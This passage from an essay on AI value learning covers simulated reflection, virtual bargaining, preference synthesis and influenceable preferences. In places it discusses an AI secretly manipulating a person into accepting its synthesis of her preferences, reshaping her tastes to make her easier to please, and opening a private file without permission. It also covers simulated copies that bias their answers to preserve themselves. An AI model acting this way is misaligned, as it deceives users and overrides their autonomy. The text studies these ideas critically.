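Suppose that each year of thought moves the simulated person's views by a random step of about one unit. After 100 years she will typically be 10 units from where she started, and after 10,000 years 100 units. Suppose instead that good arguments also pull her a tenth of the way back towards some stable view each year. She will then typically stay within about 2.3 units of that view, however long she continues. If reflection works like this, the developer can let it run until her views settle, but if it is only a random walk, the answer depends on when the developer stops it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*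 similarly objects that the proposal replaces the question of right and wrong with the question of how long to run the simulation. People have thought about right and wrong for thousands of years, but they have few intuitions about how long the simulation should run.

An AI could check for drift by starting several simulations of her from slightly different mornings. If they end up very different from each other, the extrapolation has a large spread in Yudkowsky's sense, and the AI should not act on any one of them. Agreement would be reassuring but not conclusive, because isolation might distort them all in the same direction.

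Yudkowsky thought that an extrapolation should not show who someone would become by making decisions "alone in a padded cell". People normally become wiser partly by talking to others, and he wanted to include the social forces that make them nicer. Christiano's model can create copies of itself to talk to, but a thousand copies of the smoker share her blind spots, and talking to them doesn't replace talking to her brother. Cindy has less time to drift, because each round returns her to the same morning among the same people. Her notes can still drift, and she has one day to decide whether to trust a gigabyte of conclusions that she doesn't remember reaching.

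If the simulation includes other people, the status games that may shape people's moral views would exist there too, and the simulated people might become very good at winning them.

### Can a process that might fail define what someone wants?

Armstrong argues that these problems rule out indirect normativity as a definition of human values. We can already describe how the process might fail. It might choose a siren world, which looks wonderful but hides something terrible, or social pressure might twist the people inside the process. If human values were by definition whatever the process produced, the process could not be wrong, and it would make no sense to say that certain precautions should prevent these failures but can't guarantee it.

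If an AI treats the simulated smoker's conclusion as evidence of what the real smoker wants, then her objection to it is also evidence, and the AI may reconsider. If the AI instead treats the conclusion as what she wants by definition, it can only take her objection as a sign that she hasn't thought about it for long enough.

One reader replied that the people inside the process can reason about its failures as well as we can. They could develop a theory of what might go wrong, isolate parts of the process and inspect them from outside. They can also prevent any failure they can anticipate, so our identifying a possible failure doesn't show that it would happen.

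Armstrong called this an almost fully general counterargument, because it leaves every problem to wiser versions of ourselves. He had thought of some of these failures himself, but he did not trust an idealised version of someone else to think of them, or to think of them before it had changed too much to care. Including many different people would help, but it would make the process more vulnerable to bad social dynamics.

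Another reader thought that the people entering the process need to know only the core considerations and could work out the rest from those. Armstrong agreed, but saw a theory of human values as a direct way to supply part of that core. When asked why problems should be easier to solve now than later, he said that we understand the pressures on us better than those on our simulated successors, and agree more with our own values than with values they might develop. So he would try to settle questions about values early and leave technical problems to the simulated people.

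This division of labour seems sensible, though it narrows the purpose of the process. Christiano wanted to delegate the philosophy because there might be no time to do it first. The reply to Armstrong is also weakest against gradual failures. People can fix an error in their reasoning if they notice it, but the smoker will find nothing wrong when she inspects the process if forty years in a room have changed what she counts as an error.

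### The simulated people

If a detailed simulation of Cindy can feel boredom or fear, an AI that runs one has created a conscious being. Writers on AI call harm to conscious beings inside a computer *mind crime*. Nobody knows whether such a simulation would be conscious, but the AI could run so many that even a small probability matters. A million one-day rounds with 1,000 Cindys each would add up to about 2.7 million years of experience.

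The AI may not need to run the simulations in full. A person can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without working out the moves, and an AI might predict Cindy's conclusions in a similarly abstract way. Christiano expected the AI in his 2021 version to reason about future people so abstractly that it couldn't predict any of their individual statements. But a rough prediction is more likely to be wrong. A commenter in *Superintelligence 21* considered a different proposal, in which an AI guesses what other civilisations would value, and suggested that the easiest and most accurate way to model a civilisation might be to simulate its members' minds completely. A developer who wants accurate answers therefore has a reason to use the kind of simulation that is most likely to suffer.

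A reader asked what would happen to all the Cindys afterwards, and suggested saving them to disk so that they could live in the good future they had helped bring about. Leake agreed, and added that the AI could instead delete them and recompute them later, since the process is deterministic. If Leake were the user, these "local deaths" would be acceptable in exchange for a better chance of saving the world.

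Saving the copies prevents their deletion but doesn't protect them during the day. A Cindy who reads the question on her screen learns that she is in a counterfactual and has until evening to make progress on a problem that may decide the fate of the world. With 1,000 Cindys in each of a million rounds, there would be a billion such days, and some would go badly. The real Cindy agreed to this in advance, and each copy remembers agreeing, but it isn't obvious that one person can consent on behalf of a billion others who have to live through it. A copy who changes her mind can do little except write something in the answer file.

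What she writes there helps determine the AI's goal, so the copies' interests are also a problem for accuracy. Copies that would rather not be deleted can ask for a goal that gives them a long and comfortable life, whether or not the real Cindy would have wanted that. The reluctance of Christiano's future people to report mistakes that led to their own existence creates a similar problem.

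## Simulating a negotiation with the person

A copy of Cindy that asks for a long and comfortable life has an interest of her own, and under QACI that interest only makes her answer less accurate. In a negotiation, such interests help shape the result, because both sides press for what they want and settle on something both can accept. Yonatan's first suggestion for the extraction step was to simulate a negotiation.

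### Agreements that nobody discusses

According to virtual bargaining, the theory Sotala draws on, people already do something like this with each other. In *Unwritten rules*, Misyak, Melkonyan and colleagues (2014) add that the agreement must be *common knowledge*, meaning that each person knows what it would be, knows that the other knows, and so on.

In a game called Hi–Lo, two players each choose "Hi" or "Lo" without talking. Each gets $10 if both choose Hi, $1 if both choose Lo, and nothing if their choices differ. Nearly everyone chooses Hi, but simulating the other player doesn't explain why, because the first player would have to simulate someone who is simulating the first player, and neither simulation could finish. The theory avoids this problem by having each player ask what the two of them would agree on.

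The reasoning of the walker and her assistant can be circular in the same way. She may have left no instructions about the groceries because she expects the assistant to order them, and the assistant should order them partly because she expects it to.

*How could we make a social robot?* (Chater, 2023) describes experiments in which one player, the sender, sees what is under three boxes and can put a single token on one of them to guide a partner. Both players gain points if the partner opens a box with a banana and lose points if it has a scorpion. With one banana and two scorpions, senders mark the banana. With two bananas and one scorpion, they typically switch at once to marking the scorpion, and the partner opens the other two boxes, even though the players are anonymous and get a new partner every time. Senders switch much less often when they know that the partner hasn't heard about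 the second banana, which supports the condition about common knowledge.

Players in that game want the same thing, but *Virtual bargaining* (Misyak and Chater, 2014) tests a game in which their interests conflict. Each player can cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation earns 30 points each and mutual defection 20, but someone who defects against a cooperator earns 40. A third option, the boobytrap, works like cooperating except that the player who chooses it earns 1 point less and a defector who meets it gets −100.

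On the standard theory both players defect. Setting a trap always earns a point less than cooperating, so nobody should expect the other to set one. But two people who could negotiate would agree to set traps some of the time. If each does so with probability *q*, a defector earns on average

40 × (1 − *q*) − 100 × *q* = 40 − 140*q*

which is less than the 30 points from cooperating whenever *q* is above 1/14, or about 7 per cent.

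Eighteen students played the game. Without the trap, they defected 92.5 per cent of the time. In the full game, they defected 8.9 per cent of the time and set traps 21.7 per cent of the time, and no pair ended in mutual defection. These results fit virtual bargaining much better than the standard theory, but Misyak and Chater accept that there are other explanations. Some players may enjoy seeing a defector lose, or may choose traps by mistake often enough to deter everyone else. Misyak and Chater propose experiments to distinguish between these explanations.

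Even a perfect fit would not show that people imagine a negotiation. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of research on moral thinking, notes that people often behave as if they had negotiated, without consciously simulating what anyone would say. For example, two colleagues who always take the same ends of a table may just be repeating what worked last time. This slightly weakens the support the theory gives to *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*.

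### The Nash bargaining solution

To work out which agreement people would reach, Misyak and colleagues use a rule from the mathematician John Nash. Let *u*<sub>A</sub> and *u*<sub>B</sub> be what a plan is worth to each party. Let *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>B</sub> be what each gets if the negotiation fails, which economists call the *disagreement point*. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the plan with the highest value of

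(*u*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub>) × (*u*<sub>B</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>)

among the plans that leave neither party worse off than failure. Without that restriction, two losses would multiply to a positive number.

Nash derived the rule from a few simple conditions. For example, the parties never settle for one plan when another is better for both, and measuring one party's utility in different units doesn't change the result. The product also penalises lopsided plans. A plan worth 10 to one party and 1 to the other has a higher total than a plan worth 5 to each, but a lower product (10 compared with 25). Misyak and Chater think real bargainers would choose the second plan too, because the disadvantaged party would never accept the first.

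Suppose A and B have to carry a table. In plan X, A takes the nearer end and B walks round to the far end, which is worth 9 to A and 1 to B. In plan Y, they share the walking, which is worth 6 to each.

| If they fail to agree | Product for plan X | Product for plan Y | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both get 0 | 9 × 1 = 9 | 6 × 6 = 36 | Y |
| A gets 0 and punishes B, who gets −20 | 9 × 21 = 189 | 6 × 26 = 156 | X |

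In the second row, A is the despot and B the servant. A still prefers X and B still prefers Y by the same amounts, but B now has much more to lose if they fail to agree. The agreement switches to X once failure would leave B below −9.

A can also get plan X without punishing anyone. If A could almost carry the table alone, so that failure was worth 8 to A and 0 to B, plan Y would leave A worse off than failure, so X would be the only plan left.

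People take this sort of power into account without discussing it. In an example from *The Paradox of Social Interaction*, a gangster walks into a restaurant with his sidekick and heads for the best seat, and the sidekick goes straight to the worst one, by the toilets. An AI that assumed their agreement showed what each of them wants would conclude that the sidekick prefers that seat. Simulating a negotiation predicts what people will accept, which depends on their power as well as their preferences.

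### Who sits across the table

In Yonatan's version, the person negotiates with the AI, so the AI needs something to bargain for. If its only goal is to fulfil her preferences, its utility is the same as hers, and the product becomes (*u* − *d*)², which is highest for the plan she likes best. But the AI needs her utility function to calculate this, so the negotiation adds nothing.

If the AI has goals of its own, it will trade her wishes against them, and she will get worse terms as it becomes more capable. If it could get most of what it wanted without her, it would be in the same position as A when A can almost carry the table alone. Misyak and colleagues account for friendship between the parties by adding each party's concern for the other to the utilities. The AI would therefore have to care about her before the negotiation began, because negotiating can't make it care.

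It seems more useful to have the AI simulate a negotiation between people. The walker's assistant could work out what she and her brother would agree about the loan. A developer could also have the AI simulate a negotiation between the smoker at breakfast and the same smoker at six, though the smoker at six would have an advantage because that is when the smoker walks past the shop and can buy cigarettes.

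### Threats and outside options

Suppose the assistant considers three plans for the brother. The woman is glad to help him, so a loan is worth a little to her, but she doesn't want to give the money away. If they don't agree, he gets 0, and the columns on the right show the products for three ways he might then treat her.

| Plan | Worth to her | Worth to him | He takes it well (she gets 0) | He avoids her for months (−6) | He cuts her off (−12) |
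|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend £2,000 | 2 | 3 | **6** | 24 | 42 |
| Lend £5,000 | 1 | 5 | 5 | **35** | 65 |
| Give £5,000 | −3 | 8 | She refuses | 24 | **72** |

The worse he would treat her if she refused, the more she gives him. He never has to threaten her, because she knows him well enough to predict how he would react. Simulating the negotiation more accurately won't remove this pressure, and may reproduce it more reliably.

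Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, count an agreement only if it is free from deception, manipulation and coercion. They measure each party's gains from a "non-cooperative baseline". Someone still has to specify that baseline, and it is hard to exclude threats from it while keeping legitimate advantages. Suppose the brother would take any refusal well, but a bank has offered him a loan worth 4 to him. The woman's £2,000 is no longer enough, so they agree on £5,000, just as they did when he would have avoided her for months. Most people would say he was entitled to mention the bank.

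One possible test is what the brother would do if the woman had never been able to lend. He would still go to the bank, but he would have no reason to avoid her. However, he might avoid her after a refusal because he was hurt, without trying to influence her. A developer who ruled out every such reaction would have the woman negotiate with a brother who has no feelings. The developer's choice of which reactions to allow is a normative assumption that the simulation can't supply.

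### What each party knows

The Nash formula takes each person's utilities as input, including how strongly they prefer one plan to another. It can combine preference specifications, but a separate step has to extract them before the bargaining starts.

A developer could avoid the formula by having a simulated woman and a simulated brother talk until they reach a deal. The result would depend on how well each simulation bargains. If the simulated woman is as over-trusting as the Columbia group's digital twins, she might accept a promise of repayment that the real woman would dismiss.

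Real negotiators also bluff. Chater cites a theorem by economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite about a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an item. Each has a reason to misstate that valuation. As a result, under fairly general conditions, no procedure can guarantee that they trade whenever both would gain, unless someone subsidises the deal or forces them to take part.

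An accurate simulation could do better here than real talks, because the AI could look up the lowest offer each simulated person would accept and ignore what they claimed. But people who knew an AI would do this might start bluffing earlier. For example, the brother could exaggerate his troubles in every letter, since the assistant learns about him from them.

The AI must also decide which facts the simulated negotiators know. When people use virtual bargaining, each must rely only on common knowledge, because private information would lead them to different plans. In an example from Misyak and colleagues, one end of the table is sticky with fresh paint. If only the servant has noticed, the despot will walk towards the paint unless the servant speaks up. Levine and colleagues instead imagine bargainers with perfect information. If the assistant knows about the brother's gambling debts and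 the woman doesn't, the simulated negotiation would take the debts into account only under perfect information. Common knowledge is the better standard for predicting what the two of them would have settled on in person, while perfect information is better for finding a deal that she would not regret.

Chater doubts that existing theories of bargaining can handle cases like this. Status, reputation and precedent affect real agreements, and he expects explaining how people reach them to be about as hard as explaining human intelligence as a whole. He also thought language models were very far from having the necessary social skills, but he was writing about GPT-3, and later models are much better. Even with a better model, someone still has to choose the disagreement point and the facts.

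### Agreement as a goal for AI

These difficulties count against using a negotiation to find out what one person wants. But when several people want different things, they may have no shared preference, and reaching an agreement may be a better goal.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences, whether one person's or everyone's combined. Preferences change and conflict between contexts, and people construct them from reasons and values that a ranking leaves out. A system that adds up many people's stated preferences also gives them a reason to exaggerate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards that suit its role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. For a personal assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant.

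This could change what the walker's assistant does. She might prefer that it lie to her brother and say she has no savings. A standard for assistants might forbid such lies. She would lose a convenient excuse, but she would have a reason to agree because she could then believe what other people's assistants tell her.

Levine and colleagues defend a similar view based on *contractualism*, a family of theories in which people with different values decide what to do by asking what they would agree to under fair conditions. They argue that this prevents one party from imposing its values on the rest. An assistant should follow its user's wishes, but not to the point of severely harming others or stopping their assistants from working.

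Real negotiations are slow, so Levine and colleagues propose that an AI choose between cheaper substitutes. It can simulate the negotiation, or apply a rule that past negotiations have produced. In their example, a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but every neighbour has agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve. A system that understood what the rule was for could allow the party. They suggest choosing the method *m* with the highest expected value of

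product of everyone's gains − cost of using *m*

A rule might lead to a plan with a product of 30, while a simulated negotiation would find one with a product of 36. The simulation is then worth running if the extra resources it needs, compared with applying the rule, are worth less than the gain of 6.

The subtraction creates a problem that the Nash solution doesn't have. Measuring the brother's utility in units half as large doubles every product. The best plan stays the same, but the extra 6 becomes 12 while the cost of the simulation doesn't change. Someone therefore has to fix a common scale for different people's utilities, and avoiding this was one of the Nash solution's advantages. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as only one way to make their proposal precise.

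Another concern is that bargaining favours people who can refuse. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. The Nash solution is an even split, which is also the most common result in many experiments. Misyak and Chater suggest adding a third player who receives a share but has no say. They think virtual bargaining might predict a smaller share for this player than for the one who can refuse, and they cite earlier data suggesting that fairness may matter little.

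Children, animals and future generations are often bystanders. A simulated negotiation can include them and let them refuse a deal, which they can't do in real life. But the developer then decides how much power they have by choosing what happens to everyone else when they refuse.

### Tests with language models

*Social Contract AI* (Fränken, Kwok and colleagues, 2023) is an early attempt to have a language model learn a group's unwritten rules. Copies of GPT-4 played the ultimatum game as simulated users. All the users in a group usually followed one hidden policy, such as "be selfish when making offers". Another copy played the assistant. After each round of games, a separate copy read what had happened and rewrote the assistant's policy to match the users' behaviour.

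The assistant's offers closely matched the users' after a single revision. In groups that were 80 per cent selfish and 20 per cent altruistic, it became selfish in about 80 per cent of the runs and altruistic in the rest. But an assistant that had learned to be selfish with dollars made very different offers when dividing grams of medicine, and the altruistic policy that the researchers had given it at the start strongly influenced those offers. The assistant also learned more slowly when altruistic users were rude.

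Fränken and colleagues' assistant was inspired by virtual bargaining, but it copies what people already do instead of simulating a negotiation, and what people do can be far from anything they would agree to. The selfish users offered their partners nothing, and in the ultimatum game that offer has a Nash product of zero. It's also not obvious that a group with one altruist for every four selfish members would agree to pick one of the two policies at random.

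Levine and colleagues tested simulated negotiation on four models: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini. They first developed their prompts on stories in which a stranger offers a man called Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property. In the easy cases, the stranger offers less than $20 for something like breaking all the neighbour's windows. In the hard cases, he offers over $1 million for something like sticking a few plastic forks in the lawn. The neighbour would presumably agree to the forks for a share of the money, so the researchers counted breaking the rule as correct in those cases, though a predicted agreement may not amount to permission.

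The main test had 240 cases about AI agents, half of them easy and half hard. In one, an agent needs a protected file and can't reach the colleague who owns it. The researchers compared four sets of instructions:

| Instruction to the model | Easy cases | Hard cases | Text generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer yes or no | Nearly perfect | Noticeably worse | Very little |
| Apply the obvious rules | Nearly perfect | Poor | Little |
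| Simulate a negotiation | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Most |
| Choose between rules and negotiation | Nearly perfect | Better than rules alone | In between |

The last approach helped most with o4-mini, the smallest of the models.

These results show that language models can follow instructions to reason about mutual benefit, and that doing so takes more computation. They provide little evidence about whether the models can predict agreements between real people. Levine and colleagues wrote the correct answers themselves, using mutual benefit as the standard, and told the negotiating models to maximise mutual benefit and ignore other moral ideas. The correct answer was to break the rule in every hard case and follow it in every easy one. The stories also state the harms and benefits, whereas a real agent would have to estimate them for a colleague it may know only from a few emails,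 and a wrong estimate could lead it to open a private file without permission.

In a more demanding test, researchers would give models information about two real people, have the models predict how the two would settle a dispute, and then have the people negotiate. Researchers could also vary what each person stands to lose if the talks fail. This would show whether a model can predict how power affects an agreement, which it would need to do before anyone could ask it to leave that effect out.

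## Turning conflicting and changing preferences into one specification

Suppose the assistant has asked its simulation of the smoker several thousand questions. The answers show that she wants a cigarette, wants to quit, wants not to want cigarettes, and wants everyone to stop talking about it. The simulation is accurate, so she would give the same answers herself. No grocery order satisfies all of these preferences, but the extraction step still has to return one specification.

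In a 2019 research agenda, Armstrong proposed a way to synthesise a person's preferences into a utility function. His theorem with Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone can't separate people's preferences from their mistakes, so he looked for preferences in the way people think. He doesn't believe anyone's brain contains a finished utility function, so the AI has to build one from fragments. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he says he is aiming for an adequate result rather than an ideal one.

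### Building from fragments

The fragments are *partial preferences*, which are judgements that one version of a situation is better than another, made within a person's mental model of that situation. The model contains only a few things. For example, someone planning a trip to the cinema pictures the film, herself and the seat beside her, and would rather have a friend in that seat. Almost everything else in the universe could be different without affecting this judgement. Each partial preference also has a weight for how strongly the person holds it.

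Armstrong looks for preferences in these models because both words and actions can mislead. When people knowingly lie, what they say differs from what they are modelling, and he takes their preferences from the model. He acknowledges that this is a normative assumption, since preferences could be defined differently.

The AI then needs to know what the parts of a mental model refer to. Armstrong would test a proposed meaning by checking its predictions. If someone claims that a pattern of brain activity means hunger, but it occurs only when the person is having sex, the claim is wrong and the pattern probably has something to do with sex.

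Most of the smoker's preferences are not on her mind at any given moment, so the AI has to elicit them with hypothetical questions. Armstrong allows only "one-step" hypotheticals, which need no lengthy description, because a long description could create a preference she didn't already have. He would also give less weight to answers about extreme situations, such as plants being conscious.

Even thousands of answers leave gaps, so the AI groups similar partial preferences and extends each group to situations the person has never considered. A fear of being mugged in a certain alley might become a general dislike of violence and theft. Armstrong thought that standard machine learning could do this. One reader valued positive conscious experiences but had no way to tell which physical systems have them, and doubted that machine learning would find a way. Armstrong agreed that machine learning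 could not do this yet, and thought the problem was part of the earlier step of working out what people's concepts refer to.

Finally, the AI adds up the weighted preferences. Armstrong expects this to resolve most contradictions, because few preferences are exact opposites. For example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play aggressive online games. Armstrong treats preferences about one's own identity more carefully, because they seem more fragile. Suppose the woman wants to be generous to her brother and also wants to be someone who sticks to her resolutions. One plan scores 9 and 1 on these preferences, and another scores 4 and 4. Addition favours the first plan by 10 to 8. Armstrong suggests something close to judging each plan by its lower score, which favours the second plan by 4 to 1.

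### Weights and order

A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wanting not to want cigarettes. In Armstrong's method, meta-preferences change the weights of other preferences. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic reply, describes the method as sorting partial preferences into levels and combining them from the top down.

Suppose the smoker's craving has a weight of 6 and her wish for healthy lungs a weight of 4. A pack is then worth 6 − 4 = 2, so the assistant orders it. But she also has a meta-preference of weight 3 against acting on cravings, and above that a preference of weight 2 against being so hard on herself. Suppose each of these subtracts its weight from that of the preference directly below it. If we work from the top down, the 3 falls to 1, which reduces the craving to 5. The pack is worth 5 − 4 = 1, and the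 assistant still orders it. If we work from the bottom up, the full 3 is subtracted from the craving first, so the pack is worth 3 − 4 = −1 and the assistant doesn't order it. Her preference against being hard on herself then reduces the meta-preference to 1, but too late to affect the craving.

A person can also have a meta-preference about the method of synthesis. *Full toy model for preference learning* works through the agenda with a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes. The robot reports slightly different weights when the wording of a question changes, and it might want to subtract the standard deviation of its answers from each weight before adding the weights up. If the standard deviation is 3 for the smoker's craving and 0.5 for her concern about her lungs, this subtraction is enough to reverse the original decision.

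| Method | Craving | Healthy lungs | Value of a pack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the meta-preferences | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Apply them from the top down | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Apply them from the bottom up | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Only subtract the variation in her answers | 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 |

Working from the top down seems most sensible, but someone has to sort her preferences into levels first. "I don't want to be so hard on myself" could be a comment on her resolution to quit or a description of the person she would like to be. If it only describes the person she would like to be, it doesn't reduce the 3, and the assistant leaves out the cigarettes.

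The robot example shows how filling gaps can go wrong. The robot would rather have a cube on the floor than on the conveyor belt, which carries things out of the room, but it has no such preference about eggs. The method therefore can't compare eggs on the belt with eggs elsewhere, so it gives the two groups the same average value. This gives some positions on the belt a positive value, although common sense suggests that none of them is good. The robot avoids this problem because it has a meta-preference that only the sorting bins should matter, which is strong enough to cancel the values given to the belt. A person might not have a meta-preference that corrects every such error.

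Armstrong accepts that the method involves many arbitrary choices. He wrote them down so that people could criticise them, and he told the Future of Life Institute that if a small change to the synthesis led to disaster, something would be wrong with the whole approach. He expects a person's general preferences to provide some protection. For instance, a strong preference against killing everyone should outweigh a strange conclusion drawn from her views on pain and autonomy. The smoker's case meets this standard, since neither basket is a disaster. We can be less confident about an AI that searches a huge range of options, because two utility functions that rank groceries the same way can still give completely different futures the highest score.

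### Whether to insist on a single ranking

Human preferences are far from being a utility function, but Armstrong wants to turn them into one because people's choices otherwise depend on the order in which they meet the options. Someone might swap chocolate mousse for cherry pie, then swap that for maple pie, and refuse to swap back to the mousse because she has noticed she is going in a circle. If she had started with a different dessert, she would have ended with a different one. Armstrong also worries that preferences that don't fit a utility function may drift. He thinks people will push themselves towards consistency anyway as they get better at changing their own minds, and he has noticed some investment bankers doing this with money.

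Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that utility functions do not account for the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a strict utility function. They could instead use a *partial order*, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others undecided, or assign probabilities to rankings, such as a 70 per cent chance that A is better than B.

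Eckersley also proves a lower bound on the uncertainty this requires. Suppose someone's principles imply that A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Leaving only the last comparison undecided doesn't work, because the first two already imply that A is better than C. At least two of the comparisons have to be uncertain. Eckersley meant the theorem for conflicts between ethical principles about whole populations, but the same logic applies to one woman's preferences among desserts.

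An AI with a partial order still needs a rule for handling undecided pairs. Eckersley suggests doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random or looking harder for a clearly better option, and admits that none of these is ideal. "Undecided" is a useful result for the walker's assistant because the assistant can usually wait for her to come home. A system that has to act immediately will need some way to choose, which brings back the arbitrary choices Armstrong tried to list.

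### The hardest gap and what followed

Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that human values are contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and that only the last is really hard to deal with. He gives the example of a people bred to want very strongly to be slaves, although they don't particularly enjoy it. Objections to slavery normally assume coercion and misery, and people's wishes and enjoyment usually go together. Here they don't, so someone who has never thought about such a case has no preference about it for an AI to find.

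He therefore recommends caution about futures in which people's moral categories stop working. He doesn't object to a future just because it is very different, and thinks *Star Trek* would be fine because its characters still make recognisably human decisions. In the toy model, a cautious robot might press a button to stop strange glowing objects arriving on the belt, because it can't tell whether they count as cubes.

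When he published the agenda, Armstrong put the chance that it would lead to a safe AI at 10 per cent or more, and the chance that some of its ideas would help other approaches at 95 per cent. He later concentrated on a problem close to the one he had called hardest. In another interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he discusses what to do when the concepts in a model no longer work. Physicists' concept of energy changed slightly with relativity, but the new concept was clearly continuous with the old one. An AI would need to extend a person's concepts in a similar way. However, physicists could check their new concept against experiments, while no experiment shows whether an AI has extended "slavery" correctly.

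The agenda also left out how to combine different people's utility functions and what to do about preferences that refer to themselves. One such preference is nearly universal. If a machine tells people what they really want, many will reject the answer simply because it came from a machine. Armstrong suggested involving the person in the synthesis and perhaps, if the result was clearly safe, having the AI subtly manipulate her into accepting it. One reader asked why the AI shouldn't just let her change the result, since she would trust the AI less if she found out about the manipulation.

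### Two rules for a person who changes

Armstrong's utility function describes a person at one moment or over a short period. An assistant that works for someone for years has to decide which year's preferences to serve.

A commenter on *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* distinguished two rules for an AI that maximises the total satisfaction of a person's preferences over time. The AI can judge each moment by what the person wants at that moment, or it can judge every moment by what she wanted at the start. The commenter called these rules "present" and "future pseudo-niceness" respectively, because a weak AI that followed either would seem nice.

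Suppose the assistant plans the woman's free time for two years. She begins as a keen walker, and left to herself she would gradually lose interest in walking and take up choral singing. The assistant has three policies to choose from:

- It can help without steering her, and book whatever she currently enjoys.
- It can make her easy to please by nudging her towards television, which is always available.
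- It can freeze her tastes by keeping news of the choir from her, so that she goes on walking but feels restless.

Each year scores between 0 and 1. The policies differ only in the second year.

| Policy | Year 1 | Year 2, by her tastes then | Year 2, by her original tastes | Total for *P*<sub>t</sub> | Total for *P*<sub>0</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help without steering | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
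| Make her easy to please | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.1 | **1.7** | 0.8 |
| Freeze her tastes | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 | **1.6** |

An AI that maximises *P*<sub>t</sub> turns her into a contented television viewer, while one that maximises *P*<sub>0</sub> keeps her on the hills, and neither AI is simply helping her.

Averaging the two rules doesn't fix this. If *P*<sub>t</sub> has weight *w* and *P*<sub>0</sub> has weight 1 − *w*, helping beats television only when *w* is below 0.25 and beats freezing only when *w* is above 0.875, so no value of *w* makes helping beat both.

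The commenter also worried that a powerful AI following the first rule might produce people who value suffering for the glory of their overlord, and that one following the second might lock in every terrible preference people have now. Kosoy's PreDCA is closer to the second rule because it uses what its user wanted before the AI existed.

### Preferences about changing

Sotala agreed that neither rule is true niceness. He suggested that a truly nice AI would also consider that people often want their preferences to keep evolving and want to resolve painful contradictions between them.

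In the example, this adds a bonus to the policy that lets the woman develop in her own way. Helping wins under *P*<sub>t</sub> only if the bonus is larger than 0.3, and under *P*<sub>0</sub> only if it is larger than 0.7. Many people might well value their development that much.

But the bonus comes from a preference, and an AI that can change her taste in hobbies may be able to change that preference too. Zinke considers this move in detail in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*. Suppose a teenager, Ann, wants to be a pop star and wants nobody to interfere with that ambition. Someone who wants to change the ambition without frustrating the second wish can remove the second wish first. If Ann has a hierarchy of such wishes, that person can remove them from the top down. A wish that protects itself, such as "let nobody change this wish", is harder to get around, but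 satisfying her other wishes could still outweigh violating it.

Zinke imagines a machine that takes this to the extreme by deleting all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and making her want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already true. If the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, for example, she wants it to have died on a Tuesday. She would then have the highest possible score on *P*<sub>t</sub>.

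Sotala's suggestion therefore works better if the AI treats the two kinds of preference differently. It could follow the woman's current taste in hobbies but judge any influence on her by the preferences about change that she had before the influence began. This would rule out the television policy, but it would also hold a 19-year-old to her sincere wish never to become like her parents. Respecting her may require this, though many people are glad that nobody held them to what they wanted at 19.

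### Influence in general

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) provides a formal language for such cases. The usual model of an AI's decisions has a fixed reward function. This one has a family of them,

*R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′)

where *s* is the situation, *a* the AI's action, *s*′ the situation that follows and *θ* the person's values, which the AI's actions can change. The same event can get different scores under different values of *θ*, just as an evening of television does for the walker and the viewer. The work shows that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward questionable influence in this setting. It then compares eight natural notions of alignment and concludes that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical.

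The woman's two years show how some plausible rules can run into this trade-off:

- *Judge everything by her final preferences.* The AI has even more reason to make her easy to please, because her tastes at the end now decide the score for both years.
- *Plan only for the present.* All three policies score 0.7 in the first year, so the AI has no reason to steer her. It also has no reason to help her save for retirement, and it may still change her tastes by accident.
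- *Require an improvement by both measures.* Suppose that doing nothing would score 1.0 on each. Helping her fails this test because it scores 0.9 on *P*<sub>0</sub>, while freezing her tastes passes. If the AI had to satisfy every set of tastes she might ever develop, it would find very little that it was allowed to do.
- *Judge each year by what she would have wanted without the AI's influence.* This favours helping, since she would have become a singer. But the AI has to simulate a life without it, and any assistant that reads someone's letters and plans her weekends affects her tastes somehow.

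The last rule seems the most promising for a choice between hobbies, but it works less well for the smoker, who may want the AI to influence her. Without that influence she would go on craving cigarettes, so a rule that protects her natural development would also protect the craving. The rule also assumes that the influences it leaves in place, such as advertising and friends who smoke, are more legitimate than the AI's.

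Zinke argues that changing someone's preferences is sometimes right. Ann has a terrible voice that singing lessons won't improve, so her parents might encourage an interest in painting. Zinke considers the principle that one should satisfy people's actual preferences if possible, and change them only if not. This principle lets Ann's parents encourage painting but rules out the machine. Zinke doubts, however, that the value of satisfied preferences alone can justify it. The principle seems to depend on a person's autonomy, or on her being the author of what she wants. If so, a developer can't derive it from a simulation of Ann's preferences, however detailed, and has to add it.

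### Old desires and new ones

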